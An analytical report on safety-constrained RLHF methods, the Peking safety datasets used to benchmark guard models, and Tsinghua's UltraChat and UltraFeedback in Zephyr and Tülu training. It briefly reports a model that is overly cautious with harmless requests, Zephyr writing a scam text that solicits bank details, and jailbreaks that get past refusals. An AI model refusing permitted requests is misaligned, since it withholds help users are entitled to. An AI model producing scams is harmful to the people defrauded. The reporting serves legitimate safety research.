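HC-RLHF deals with a different weakness, which is that nobody knows whether a finished model meets even the average limit on new prompts. It tests the model on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

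$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of $m$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the accepted risk of error. For a risk of 10 percent and a large test set, $t$ is about 1.28. If 4,000 answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 12, the bound is −0.26 and the model passes a limit of zero. With an average of −0.2, the bound would be 0.04 and the procedure would return no model. To make a pass more likely, training adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost before comparing it with the limit.

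The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2-1.5B. The team fine-tuned each on Stanford's Alpaca instructions, trained reward and cost models on the BeaverTails preferences, and used those same two models for both Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared answers to 100 unseen prompts from two Llama models, one trained with each method. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with the rest tied. A harmlessness gap that large would occur by chance alone about one time in fifteen, so that result is suggestive at best.

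The team also trained one model with each method at each of five cost limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. In 30 further runs with the smallest model and an accepted risk of 10 percent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4 percent of the time.

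The test therefore seems to work as designed, but its guarantee is narrow. It covers only the average cost, so some answers can be unsafe even when the average passes. It also assumes that users send prompts like those in the test set, which attackers will not do. And because this cost model was not trained on the safety labels, an average below zero does not mean that the typical answer is safe.

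A year later, Chittepu and colleagues returned to the problem of limiting only the average cost. Their method sorts the costs of the new and starting models' answers, compares them rank by rank, and requires the improvements to add up to a set total. When every rank has equal weight, this comes close to an ordinary limit on the average, and it did about as well as Safe RLHF (92 percent safe against 93). Four versions that gave more weight to the highest-cost answers reached 94 to 96 percent. Another that considered only the worst answers reached 97 percent but was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, one of the better versions was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.0 percent of prompts, more harmful on 19.9 percent, and tied on the rest. These gains are small compared with Safe RLHF's own improvement over the starting model.

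### Harmless answers with a high cost

Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words even when the answer is harmless. One answer refused to help get sensitive government data and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The model gave this refusal a cost of 0.70, which counts as unsafe.

Their larger test used 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, and human experts also reviewed these answers. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of them as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. A new classifier, trained on 2,500 answers labelled simply safe or unsafe, rated 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe.

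That result is hard to reconcile with the other tests. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the first Beaver cost model passed about 91 percent of a Safe RLHF model's answers, compared with 9 percent in the New Jersey test. The New Jersey prompts included jailbreaks and other tricky cases, but such a large gap suggests that something else also differed, perhaps the version of the cost model or the format of its input. The examples of keyword sensitivity are credible, but another team needs to check the failure rate.

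Pandit and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so in their view the comparisons outweigh the labels. If two answers are both safe and the safer one has a cost of −0.9, they calculate that the comparisons push the other's cost up to about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

The calculation does not match Safe RLHF's loss, which includes the safety labels of both answers in every comparison. Ten pairs therefore bring ten comparison terms and twenty label terms. For the second answer, with cost $c$, each comparison with the safer one contributes

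$$-\log\sigma(c+0.9)\;-\;\log\sigma(-c)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(c)=\sigma(-0.9-c)$, which gives $c=-0.45$. The answer stays on the safe side however many comparisons there are. A second example in the paper reports a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model already scores correctly, but the example seems to swap the safe and unsafe answers, and in the right order the loss is 0.44. The objection is sound for a cost model trained on rankings alone, like the ones in the Massachusetts experiments, but it does not show a structural flaw in the original.

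Their other change replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps any excess small. If rewards ranged up to 10, keeping the excess to 0.1 would require a penalty weight of 100. But at 30 the model was already losing much of its helpfulness, so they chose a moderate weight by trial. They acknowledge that the limit still applies to the average cost.

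Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred its answers on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 455. For helpfulness, they preferred its answers on 602 and Safe RLHF's on 503. This is a moderate improvement, but it is not yet known how much comes from the new labels and how much from the fixed penalty, which the team leaves to future work to test.

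### Cheaper ways to make the same trade-off

Constrained DPO requires less computation than reinforcement learning. It keeps the reward and cost models but uses them only to relabel existing pairs of answers. Each answer gets the score $R - \lambda C$, and the higher-scoring one usually becomes the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the relabeled pairs. If the trained model's average cost is too high, the method raises $\lambda$ and repeats the process.

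SafeDPO also drops the two scoring models. Kim and colleagues return to the strict limit on every answer and show that the ideal model would give unsafe answers a probability of zero. They approach it by editing the preference data:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other one is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

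The last rule would have discarded more than two-fifths of the pairs in the first round of Peking's data. SafeDPO also adds a margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. *BSO* (2026), which proposes another method of this type, criticises the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged, so the criticism concerns its justification more than its effect. In slides for the paper, they report nearly 100 percent safety but "at the cost of conservativeness", meaning that the model is too cautious with harmless requests.

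LARA works without training the chat model. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. Without a penalty, the system would return the first. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the value the team found for Llama-3.2-3B, the scores are 2.6 and 3.6, so it returns the second.

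The team proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a single fixed weight $\lambda$ solves Safe RLHF's constrained problem, which supports the earlier argument that a well-chosen fixed weight could match the moving multiplier. A small set of prompts is enough to find $\lambda$, because the average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises. LARA keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. It performed about as well as SafeDPO but worse than Safe RLHF.

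### Separate safety scores at frontier companies

None of these papers traces a frontier company's training method to Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* lists three company projects that score helpfulness and safety separately: one from DeepMind in 2022, Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 and one from OpenAI in 2024. It says the DeepMind and OpenAI projects combine the two scores directly, without using the safety score as a constraint. It groups Llama 2 with such methods in one passage, but in another groups it with methods that do use this constraint, including the Peking team's BeaverTails. Llama 2 and BeaverTails both came out in July 2023, and the paper does not say that either drew on the other.

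Frontier companies disclose little about their training, so a lack of published examples would be only weak evidence that they do not use a cost model with a limit.

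## BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF in Western safety classifiers and experiments

Papers on safety classifiers usually list their training and test data, so the Peking team's datasets are easier to trace into other labs than its training method. Developers use these classifiers, called guard models, to label users' prompts and a chat model's answers as safe or unsafe and filter out the unsafe ones. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF became common tests for guard models at American companies and institutes, but the large American developers do not seem to have trained on them.

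### What the datasets contain

Ji and colleagues released BeaverTails in 2023. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe its larger successor.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Main source of prompts | Anthropic's red-team collection | Language models (at least 77.6%) |
| Source of answers | Alpaca-7B | Three small Alpaca models, built on successive versions of Meta's Llama |
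| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | 3 |
| Annotators | About 70 | 28, working with AI |

BeaverTails contains 99,734 different pairs, each labeled about three times. The paper gives the dataset's size as 333,963 pairs, which is the number of labels. An earlier version has 30,207 pairs with one annotator each. More than half of the pairs in both versions are unsafe.

Most BeaverTails prompts are the opening questions of conversations in which people tried to provoke an Anthropic model. The Peking team had Alpaca-7B answer each one several times, using a setting that made the answers more varied but garbled some of them. The team filtered garbled and near-identical answers out of PKU-SafeRLHF, and reports that it has 32 percent less unclear text than BeaverTails.

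The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF depend on who suffers and what it takes to recover. Minor harm is brief and affects individuals, who recover without help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and takes national or international resources to repair. A guard model the team trained on these labels separated safe from unsafe answers with 93 percent accuracy, but it assigned the correct level to only 47 percent of minor cases and 64 percent of severe ones.

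The name PKU-SafeRLHF can refer to different versions of the dataset. The 2024 paper describes a version with mostly machine-written prompts, but some guard-model papers use "SafeRLHF" for one that shares its prompts with BeaverTails. There is also a 10,000-item sample. Two scores on "SafeRLHF" may therefore come from different data.

### Who trained on the data and who only tested on it

The Peking team trained its own guard model, BeaverDam, on BeaverTails alone. *ThinkGuard* (2025) also used BeaverTails as its main training source. A Western group at the University of Massachusetts reused the dataset's preference data in its experiments. The unsafe answers would also suit experiments on how easily further training undoes a model's refusals. Ji and colleagues warned that someone could use the same data to train a harmful assistant.

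The main American guard models have a different record:

| Guard model | Developer | Training data | Use of the Peking datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mostly synthetic prompts and answers, plus real chats and Anthropic's prompts | Tests |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Anthropic's prompts with new answers and labels, plus synthetic data | Tests |
| Aegis and Aegis 2.0 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's own labelled conversations | Aegis 2.0 discusses BeaverTails but avoids it |
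| Llama Guard | Meta | Anthropic's prompts with Meta's own answers and labels, unreleased | None documented |

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) released WildGuard's 86,759 training examples and itemised them in *WildGuard*, which lists BeaverTails and SafeRLHF only among the tests. This is strong evidence that the model was tested on the two datasets but not trained on them. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) also lists them only among the tests for IBM's model. Both cases count as "use as a test" on the four levels of uptake.

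NVIDIA gives a reason for avoiding BeaverTails. Its researchers had already built a dataset of about 26,000 labelled conversations, which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, presented as filling a gap in high-quality safety data. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, followed with 34,248 samples. They describe the harm categories in BeaverTails as broadly aligned with their own, but say that the dataset "poses issues for commercial use". Alpaca-7B wrote its answers, and Stanford had trained Alpaca on text from OpenAI models. NVIDIA used a Mistral model for most of its answers instead. (The Peking datasets also carry non-commercial licences.)

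Rao and colleagues describe the training set of the first Llama Guard as about 13,000 items built from Anthropic's prompts and Meta's in-house work. Meta has not released that data or the data for Llama Guard 3, so outsiders cannot check whether the company later added BeaverTails.

Anthropic's prompts appear in the training data of all four American classifier lines and are also the main source of prompts for BeaverTails. American developers who wanted human-written attacks could therefore take them directly from Anthropic's data. The Peking team added answers and labels, which a company can produce itself with a newer model and its own definition of harm. IBM did this with annotators who all lived in the United States.

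### What the scores show

Rao and colleagues tested guard models on the Peking datasets and several others. HarmBench here consists mainly of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. XSTest has many harmless questions that sound dangerous, and WildGuardTest is Ai2's own test. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that really are harmful (precision) with the share of harmful answers the classifier finds (recall). The last row shows what a classifier would score by calling every answer harmful, calculated from the number of safe and harmful answers in each test.

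| Classifier | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmBench | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 72.1 | 58.4 | 83.6 | 63.4 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 64.2 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.8 | 51.6 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 66.5 |
| Calling everything harmful | 72.9 | 66.7 | 62.4 | 29.8 | 29.0 |

BeaverDam has the best score on both Peking datasets and the worst on the other three. On HarmBench it does worse than the rule that labels everything harmful. Training on BeaverTails evidently taught it to reproduce Peking's labels on plain questions, but much of that skill did not carry over to jailbreaks. Part of the gap may come from its base model, the first LLaMA, which is older than the models behind WildGuard and Llama Guard 2.

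On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 2 scores slightly below the rule that labels every answer harmful, but it can still rank answers reasonably well. In IBM's tests it had the same F1 of 71.8 but an AUC of 0.819, meaning that it gave a random harmful answer a higher risk score than a random safe one about 82 percent of the time. However, its cut-off lets through many answers that the Peking annotators called unsafe. A low F1 on BeaverTails can therefore reflect a narrower definition of harm as well as poor detection.

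IBM's own results call for the same caution, because a developer who looked only at the Peking datasets would overestimate its model's advantage. IBM's larger Granite Guardian model scored 77.6 on BeaverTails and 78.0 on SafeRLHF, compared with 67.7 and 70.5 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 scored higher on XSTest (90.4 to 84.9) and on OpenAI's moderation test (79.2 to 74.5).

SafeRLHF is a less reliable test than BeaverTails. Llama Guard 2 scored 51.6 on it in Rao and colleagues' evaluation, 74.3 in Padhi and colleagues', and 87 in the Peking team's. The two American groups both used 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe answers, and random differences between samples of that size should change the score by only a point or two. They may have used different releases of SafeRLHF. In Ai2's version, even WildGuard scored lower than a rule that labels every answer harmful, which suggests a problem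 with the test or its labels. BeaverTails scores varied much less between the two American papers.

Another complication is that BeaverTails shares prompts with Anthropic's collections, which many developers used for training. A guard model may therefore have been trained on some BeaverTails test questions, though with different answers. Padhi and colleagues state that they did not account for overlap between the tests and the rival models' training data.

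Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without its 9,491 annotator-written prompts, which came from Anthropic's collections. Its BeaverTails score fell from 84.4 to 79.6 and its SafeRLHF score from 64.2 to 56.8. Its score on XSTest, which does not come from Anthropic, fell even further, from 94.7 to 81.8. The prompts seem to have been generally useful for training, so memorised questions probably explain little of the drop.

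### How good the labels are

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) audited a sample of 150 BeaverTails labels. In their system, developed at Virginia Tech and ADA University in Azerbaijan, one language model argues that an answer is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. All three work from written policies such as OpenAI's usage rules. The audit overturned 22 labels (14.67 percent), though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 21 percent. Some of the overturned labels were probably mistakes, while others may have been correct under the Peking guidelines but wrong under the policies used in the audit.

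If 15 percent of the labels in BeaverTails were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 85 percent accuracy, and a model that scored higher would have learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Learning such mistakes may partly explain BeaverDam's lead on the dataset.

A different problem with using PKU-SafeRLHF for preference training is that many of its preferred answers are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs, and the model classified 82.2 percent of the preferred answers as unsafe. This happens because the preference label marks the safer of two answers, which may still be harmful. In one example, a user asks how to hide a license plate to steal petrol, and the preferred answer suggests a way to do it. Keeping only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one left 6,962 pairs, or 16 percent.

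GPT-4o-mini's standard probably accounts for some of this. It judged about 90 percent of all the answers unsafe, compared with 55 percent for the human annotators of BeaverTails, although the two sets of answers differ. It accepted 87.2 percent of the rejected answers in Anthropic's preference data, so it was not calling everything unsafe. Users of PKU-SafeRLHF should also use the separate safety label on each answer, as Safe RLHF's cost model does.

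Other errors come from using the labels for a purpose they do not fit. BeaverTails rates an answer in the context of its question, so a hostile question with a calm, responsible answer counts as safe. Some researchers nevertheless use the labels to test whether a classifier can spot harmful prompts. *HoloAegis* (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch, which was small on average. Its classifier had an average AUC of 0.885 when given the prompts and 0.899 when given the answers. The gap was widest for illegal acts (0.798 against 0.834), where the harm often lies in the answer, and slightly reversed for sexual content.

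Cultural differences are harder to measure. The 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF include "endangering national security" and "disrupting public order", which have no direct counterpart among NVIDIA's categories. NVIDIA's include profanity and unauthorised advice, which PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't list separately. Category names don't show that Chinese and American annotators would disagree about a particular answer. Testing that would require both groups to label the same answers under the same instructions.

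### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both datasets, three years after BeaverTails came out. *AprielGuard*, a guard-model paper from December 2025, includes them among its safety tests. In early 2026, Suleymanov and colleagues tested several Western guard models on small samples of both datasets. The table gives the share of answers that each model classified correctly.

| Guard model | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | HarmBench | XSTest |
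|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 50% | 84% | 78% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B (OpenAI) | 57% | 87% | 82% | 98% |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 80% | 84% | 84% | 97% |

The BeaverTails sample was lopsided, so its scores are less alarming than they look. The reported accuracy and F1 scores together imply that at least two-thirds of its answers were labeled unsafe, so labeling every answer unsafe would have scored higher than both Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's model. Outside academics chose the tests, so the results are not evidence of uptake by Meta or OpenAI.

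NVIDIA moved away from the Peking data for testing as well as training. Ghosh and colleagues evaluated Aegis 2.0 on WildGuardTest, XSTest and OpenAI's moderation set. Academic researchers still use BeaverTails, but many now modify it first. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabels both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF because its definition of harm differs from Peking's. It keeps only prompts with at least one safe and one unsafe answer, then uses the safe answer as an example of how to correct the unsafe one.

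*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), from October, removes duplicates and discards identical pairs with contradictory labels. It also pools the published training and test sets and splits them again so that all answers to a prompt fall in the same set. Otherwise, the same question could appear in both training and testing, and a classifier could learn to base its label on the question instead of the answer.

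Researchers also still use the data for preference training. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) pairs the 10,000-item version of PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, the model that Peking University researchers used in 2023, which makes comparison with older methods easy. But the answers in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF come from small models built on early work by Meta and Stanford. Guard models in 2026 have to judge much longer output from more capable models, and a good score on BeaverTails is weak evidence that they can.

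Download counts from Hugging Face, which hosts PKU-SafeRLHF, could not fill the gaps in this record. An automated test may download the same file many times, while a company can download it once and train on it for years. Even an accurate count of downloaders would not show which of them trained on the data, tested on it, or never used it.

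## UltraChat and UltraFeedback in Western open-model training

American developers of guard models used Peking University's datasets mostly for testing, but Western open-model groups trained chat models directly on two datasets from Tsinghua's THUNLP group. UltraChat is a collection of conversations for supervised fine-tuning, and UltraFeedback is a collection of scored answers for preference training. OpenAI models generated all of the conversations in UltraChat and all of the scores in UltraFeedback, so it takes some work to separate Tsinghua's own contribution from OpenAI's.

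### Conversations between two copies of ChatGPT

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) created UltraChat, described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, by having one copy of ChatGPT play the user while another replied. They thought the first message mattered most because it sets the topic for the rest of the conversation, so they put most of their effort into varying the opening messages.

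They divided requests into three kinds:

- **Questions about the world.** ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each of those. It also wrote questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that come up most often in Wikipedia.
- **Writing tasks.** ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text and then produced more detailed versions of about 80 percent of them.
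- **Work on existing text.** ChatGPT wrote five instructions, such as to summarise or rewrite, for each passage from a large web collection. (The paper gives 10,000 passages, which would make 50,000 openings, but reports 500,000. One of the figures is probably a misprint.)

The copy playing the user tended to start acting like an assistant. To prevent this, the team used prompts that gave it a personality or reminded it of its goal. They later deleted excessive thanks from the conversations. The resulting dataset contains 1,468,352 conversations averaging about 1,470 tokens each.

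Ding and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on UltraChat. ChatGPT gave its answers to more than 300 questions an average score of 9.02 out of 10, against 8.96 for Vicuna, then the leading open chat model. Scores varied by about a point from one question to the next, so the 0.06 gap is weak evidence that UltraChat produced the better model.

### Four answers and one judge

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) created *UltraFeedback* to provide preference data at a scale that would have been too expensive with human annotators. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including about 20,000 from ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and about 10,000 from UltraChat.

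For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Pythia-12B. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to be honest, to make the answers more varied.

GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four answers together, using a written guide to what each score meant, and had to explain its scores. In a separate request, GPT-4 critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score.

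DPO needs pairs, so users had to convert the scores. In this invented example, the prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, two sentences | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: correct, but a full page | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C: two sentences, partly wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
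| D: off topic and wrong | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

Answer A has the highest mean score, so it becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is picked at random from B, C and D. If it is C, the training example consists of the prompt, A as chosen and C as rejected. DPO doesn't use the scores, so it treats A's small lead over B the same as its large lead over D.

UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which allow six comparisons, but the standard DPO version keeps only one. That version has about 61,100 training pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Cui and colleagues used 340,025 comparisons from UltraFeedback to train their own reward model.

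To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. It agreed with their majority vote 68.6 percent of the time. Random choice would have given 33 percent agreement. So GPT-4 could replace a student annotator about as well as another student could, though only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback.

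### Zephyr

Hugging Face used both datasets almost immediately. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues published their recipe in *Zephyr* in October 2023, the same month the UltraFeedback paper came out. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, and used no human annotation.

The team first fine-tuned on all of UltraChat. The resulting model made capitalisation mistakes and often began replies with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalisation, which was wrong in about 5 percent of the data, and filtered out unhelpful replies. This left about 200,000 conversations, or one in seven.

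The second stage was DPO on UltraFeedback, with one pair per prompt. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected answer at random instead of always taking the worst one, to make the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6 percent of the time and Llama 2 Chat 92.7 percent. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and code.

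Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the recipe missing, using one pass over each dataset:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| UltraChat, then fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

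The model that skipped UltraChat did not properly learn the chat format and kept printing the markers between speakers' turns. The third row is more informative about UltraFeedback. Imitating the top-scored answers made the model worse, while training on the contrast between those answers and weaker ones made it better. The dataset therefore seems valuable more for its comparisons than for its answers.

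Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Their table supports this only for MT-Bench, since the AlpacaEval score rose by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.2. The final Zephyr model did better on both tests after three passes of DPO, even though it had nearly memorised the training pairs after the first.

### Faults that users found

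Argilla, a data-annotation company, found the first serious fault when it sorted the chosen answers by score. Some had the top score of 10 but a negative critique. Argilla reported the error and narrowed it down to about 2,000 cases.

The error affected Zephyr because of how Hugging Face built its pairs. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, but Argilla found that they had used the overall score from the critique. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also describes the standard version as using the overall score. If answer D about the blue sky had wrongly received a 10, it would have become the chosen answer, and A, the best answer, would have had a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one.

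Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four separate scores, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The error affected only 2,000 cases, or about 3 percent of the prompts, so most of the changes must come from ties and from real disagreement between GPT-4's two ways of scoring.

Argilla then trained Notus, a model that differed from Zephyr only in these pairs. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34, and won 91.4 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 90.6 percent. Both gaps are too small to mean much. Where the two scoring methods disagreed, the answers were probably so close in quality that favouring one over the other in training made little difference.

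Benchmark contamination was a separate problem. Cui and colleagues put all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, into UltraFeedback, and disclosed this in their paper. They removed 48 prompts that overlapped with three other tests and advised users to check for overlap with their own tests. Hugging Face nevertheless reported a TruthfulQA score for Zephyr, and Argilla did the same for Notus before researchers at Ai2 pointed out the problem.

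Ai2 and Argilla both released cleaned versions of UltraFeedback, but the contaminated one had already spread. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *TruthfulQA contamination*, the user YodelJudo asked Stability AI, a British company, whether it had filtered out the TruthfulQA questions before training one of its models on Hugging Face's version of the dataset.

The choice of judge also makes Zephyr's results hard to interpret. GPT-4 picked the winning answers in UltraFeedback and also graded both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour models trained on its output, as well as long answers that may be wrong. A model could therefore score higher by learning GPT-4's preferences without becoming more useful to people.

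Cui and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 judgments of a chat model they trained with UltraFeedback. On average, human judges preferred its answers to those of older OpenAI models 64.3 percent of the time, close to the 67.3 percent when GPT-4 was the judge. The gap was larger on some sets of prompts. On prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for humans. On another set, humans preferred them 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent for GPT-4. The human judgments thus confirm that the model was good overall, but GPT-4's judgment on any one type of prompt could be quite inaccurate.

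None of UltraFeedback's four scores measures harm. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations, and the Zephyr team did not train for safety either. When the Zephyr team asked the model for a scam text message, it wrote one that promised a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer. *Helpful or Safe?* objects to the single chosen answer because it hides the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which is also why the Peking team rejected single labels in Safe RLHF. UltraFeedback at least keeps its four scores, so users can choose how to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness, but they cannot weigh harm because GPT-4 did not score it.

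### A controlled comparison

The Zephyr experiments used only UltraFeedback as preference data, so they could not show whether it was better than other preference datasets. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at Ai2 and the University of Washington, made that comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the fine-tuned model Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 datasets separately and tested every version on 11 benchmarks in six categories. They used Argilla's cleaned release of UltraFeedback, without the TruthfulQA questions.

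The table gives a selection. The average covers all six categories.

| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of four scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
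| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Humans | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer (NVIDIA) | Humans | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback raised the average score by 4.2 points, more than any other dataset, including some that were two to eight times larger. About 85 percent of the gain came from truthfulness and instruction-following. Reasoning improved by 3.1 points, while factual knowledge, coding and safety hardly changed.

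This is also the best evidence on how much the faults mattered. Truthfulness, measured with TruthfulQA, rose by 12.7 points even though the test questions were no longer in the training data, so leaked questions cannot explain that gain. GPT-4's bias cannot explain all of the improvement either, because separate classifiers graded truthfulness. The bias could still inflate the instruction-following score, which comes partly from AlpacaEval.

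The choice of algorithm mattered less than the data. Replacing DPO with PPO raised the UltraFeedback result from 61.0 to 62.2, and a much larger reward model brought it to 62.8. Ivison and colleagues recommended UltraFeedback as the data for their best recipe.

The tests covered one family of models from 2023. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3 8B, a newer base model, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the average by 2.8 points instead of 4.2. Perhaps better models gain less from the dataset.

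### From the data to the method

Ai2 had adopted UltraFeedback before running this comparison. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 paper, used Zephyr's DPO settings and the original dataset to train models with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest became the best open model on MT-Bench. DPO also made the answers longer, as one would expect if GPT-4 prefers long answers. Ai2's choice was not fully independent of Hugging Face's, because Nathan Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2.

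A year later Ai2 stopped using the 2023 answers and scores but adapted the UltraFeedback method for *Tulu 3* (2024). A varied pool of more recent models answered each prompt, and a newer GPT-4 model scored the answers. Ai2 also reused UltraFeedback's prompts, except for the TruthfulQA questions and the ShareGPT prompts. People had posted their ShareGPT conversations without agreeing to their use in training, and Ai2 considered the data's legal status doubtful. Together, the two exclusions removed about a third of the original prompts.

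*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, Ai2's fully open model family, whose pretraining data and weights are both public. For the preference stage, Ai2 scaled up the UltraFeedback procedure and added answers from the OLMo 2 models themselves.

Hugging Face kept using the original data for longer. When it trained *SmolLM2* (2025), a small model, its researchers compared UltraFeedback, by then more than a year old, with three other public preference datasets, one of them also from Tsinghua researchers. They found UltraFeedback "the most consistently effective", with gains in chat, general knowledge and mathematics. For fine-tuning, Hugging Face had moved from UltraChat to its own mixture, SmolTalk.

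By the end of 2025 the method was also reaching its limits. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 tried to modernise the OLMo 2 preference procedure and got no improvement. It had success with delta learning, which is based on the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. The developers take an answer from a strong model as chosen and one from a weak model as rejected, so no judge has to score them.

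This may explain why the original dataset worked so well. Its 17 models had average GPT-4 scores ranging from 2.57 to 4.50, so many pairs had a large gap. A pool of only good recent models would produce smaller gaps. Ai2's finding is therefore compatible with the Tsinghua team's decision to mix strong and weak models, though it makes their scoring step less important.

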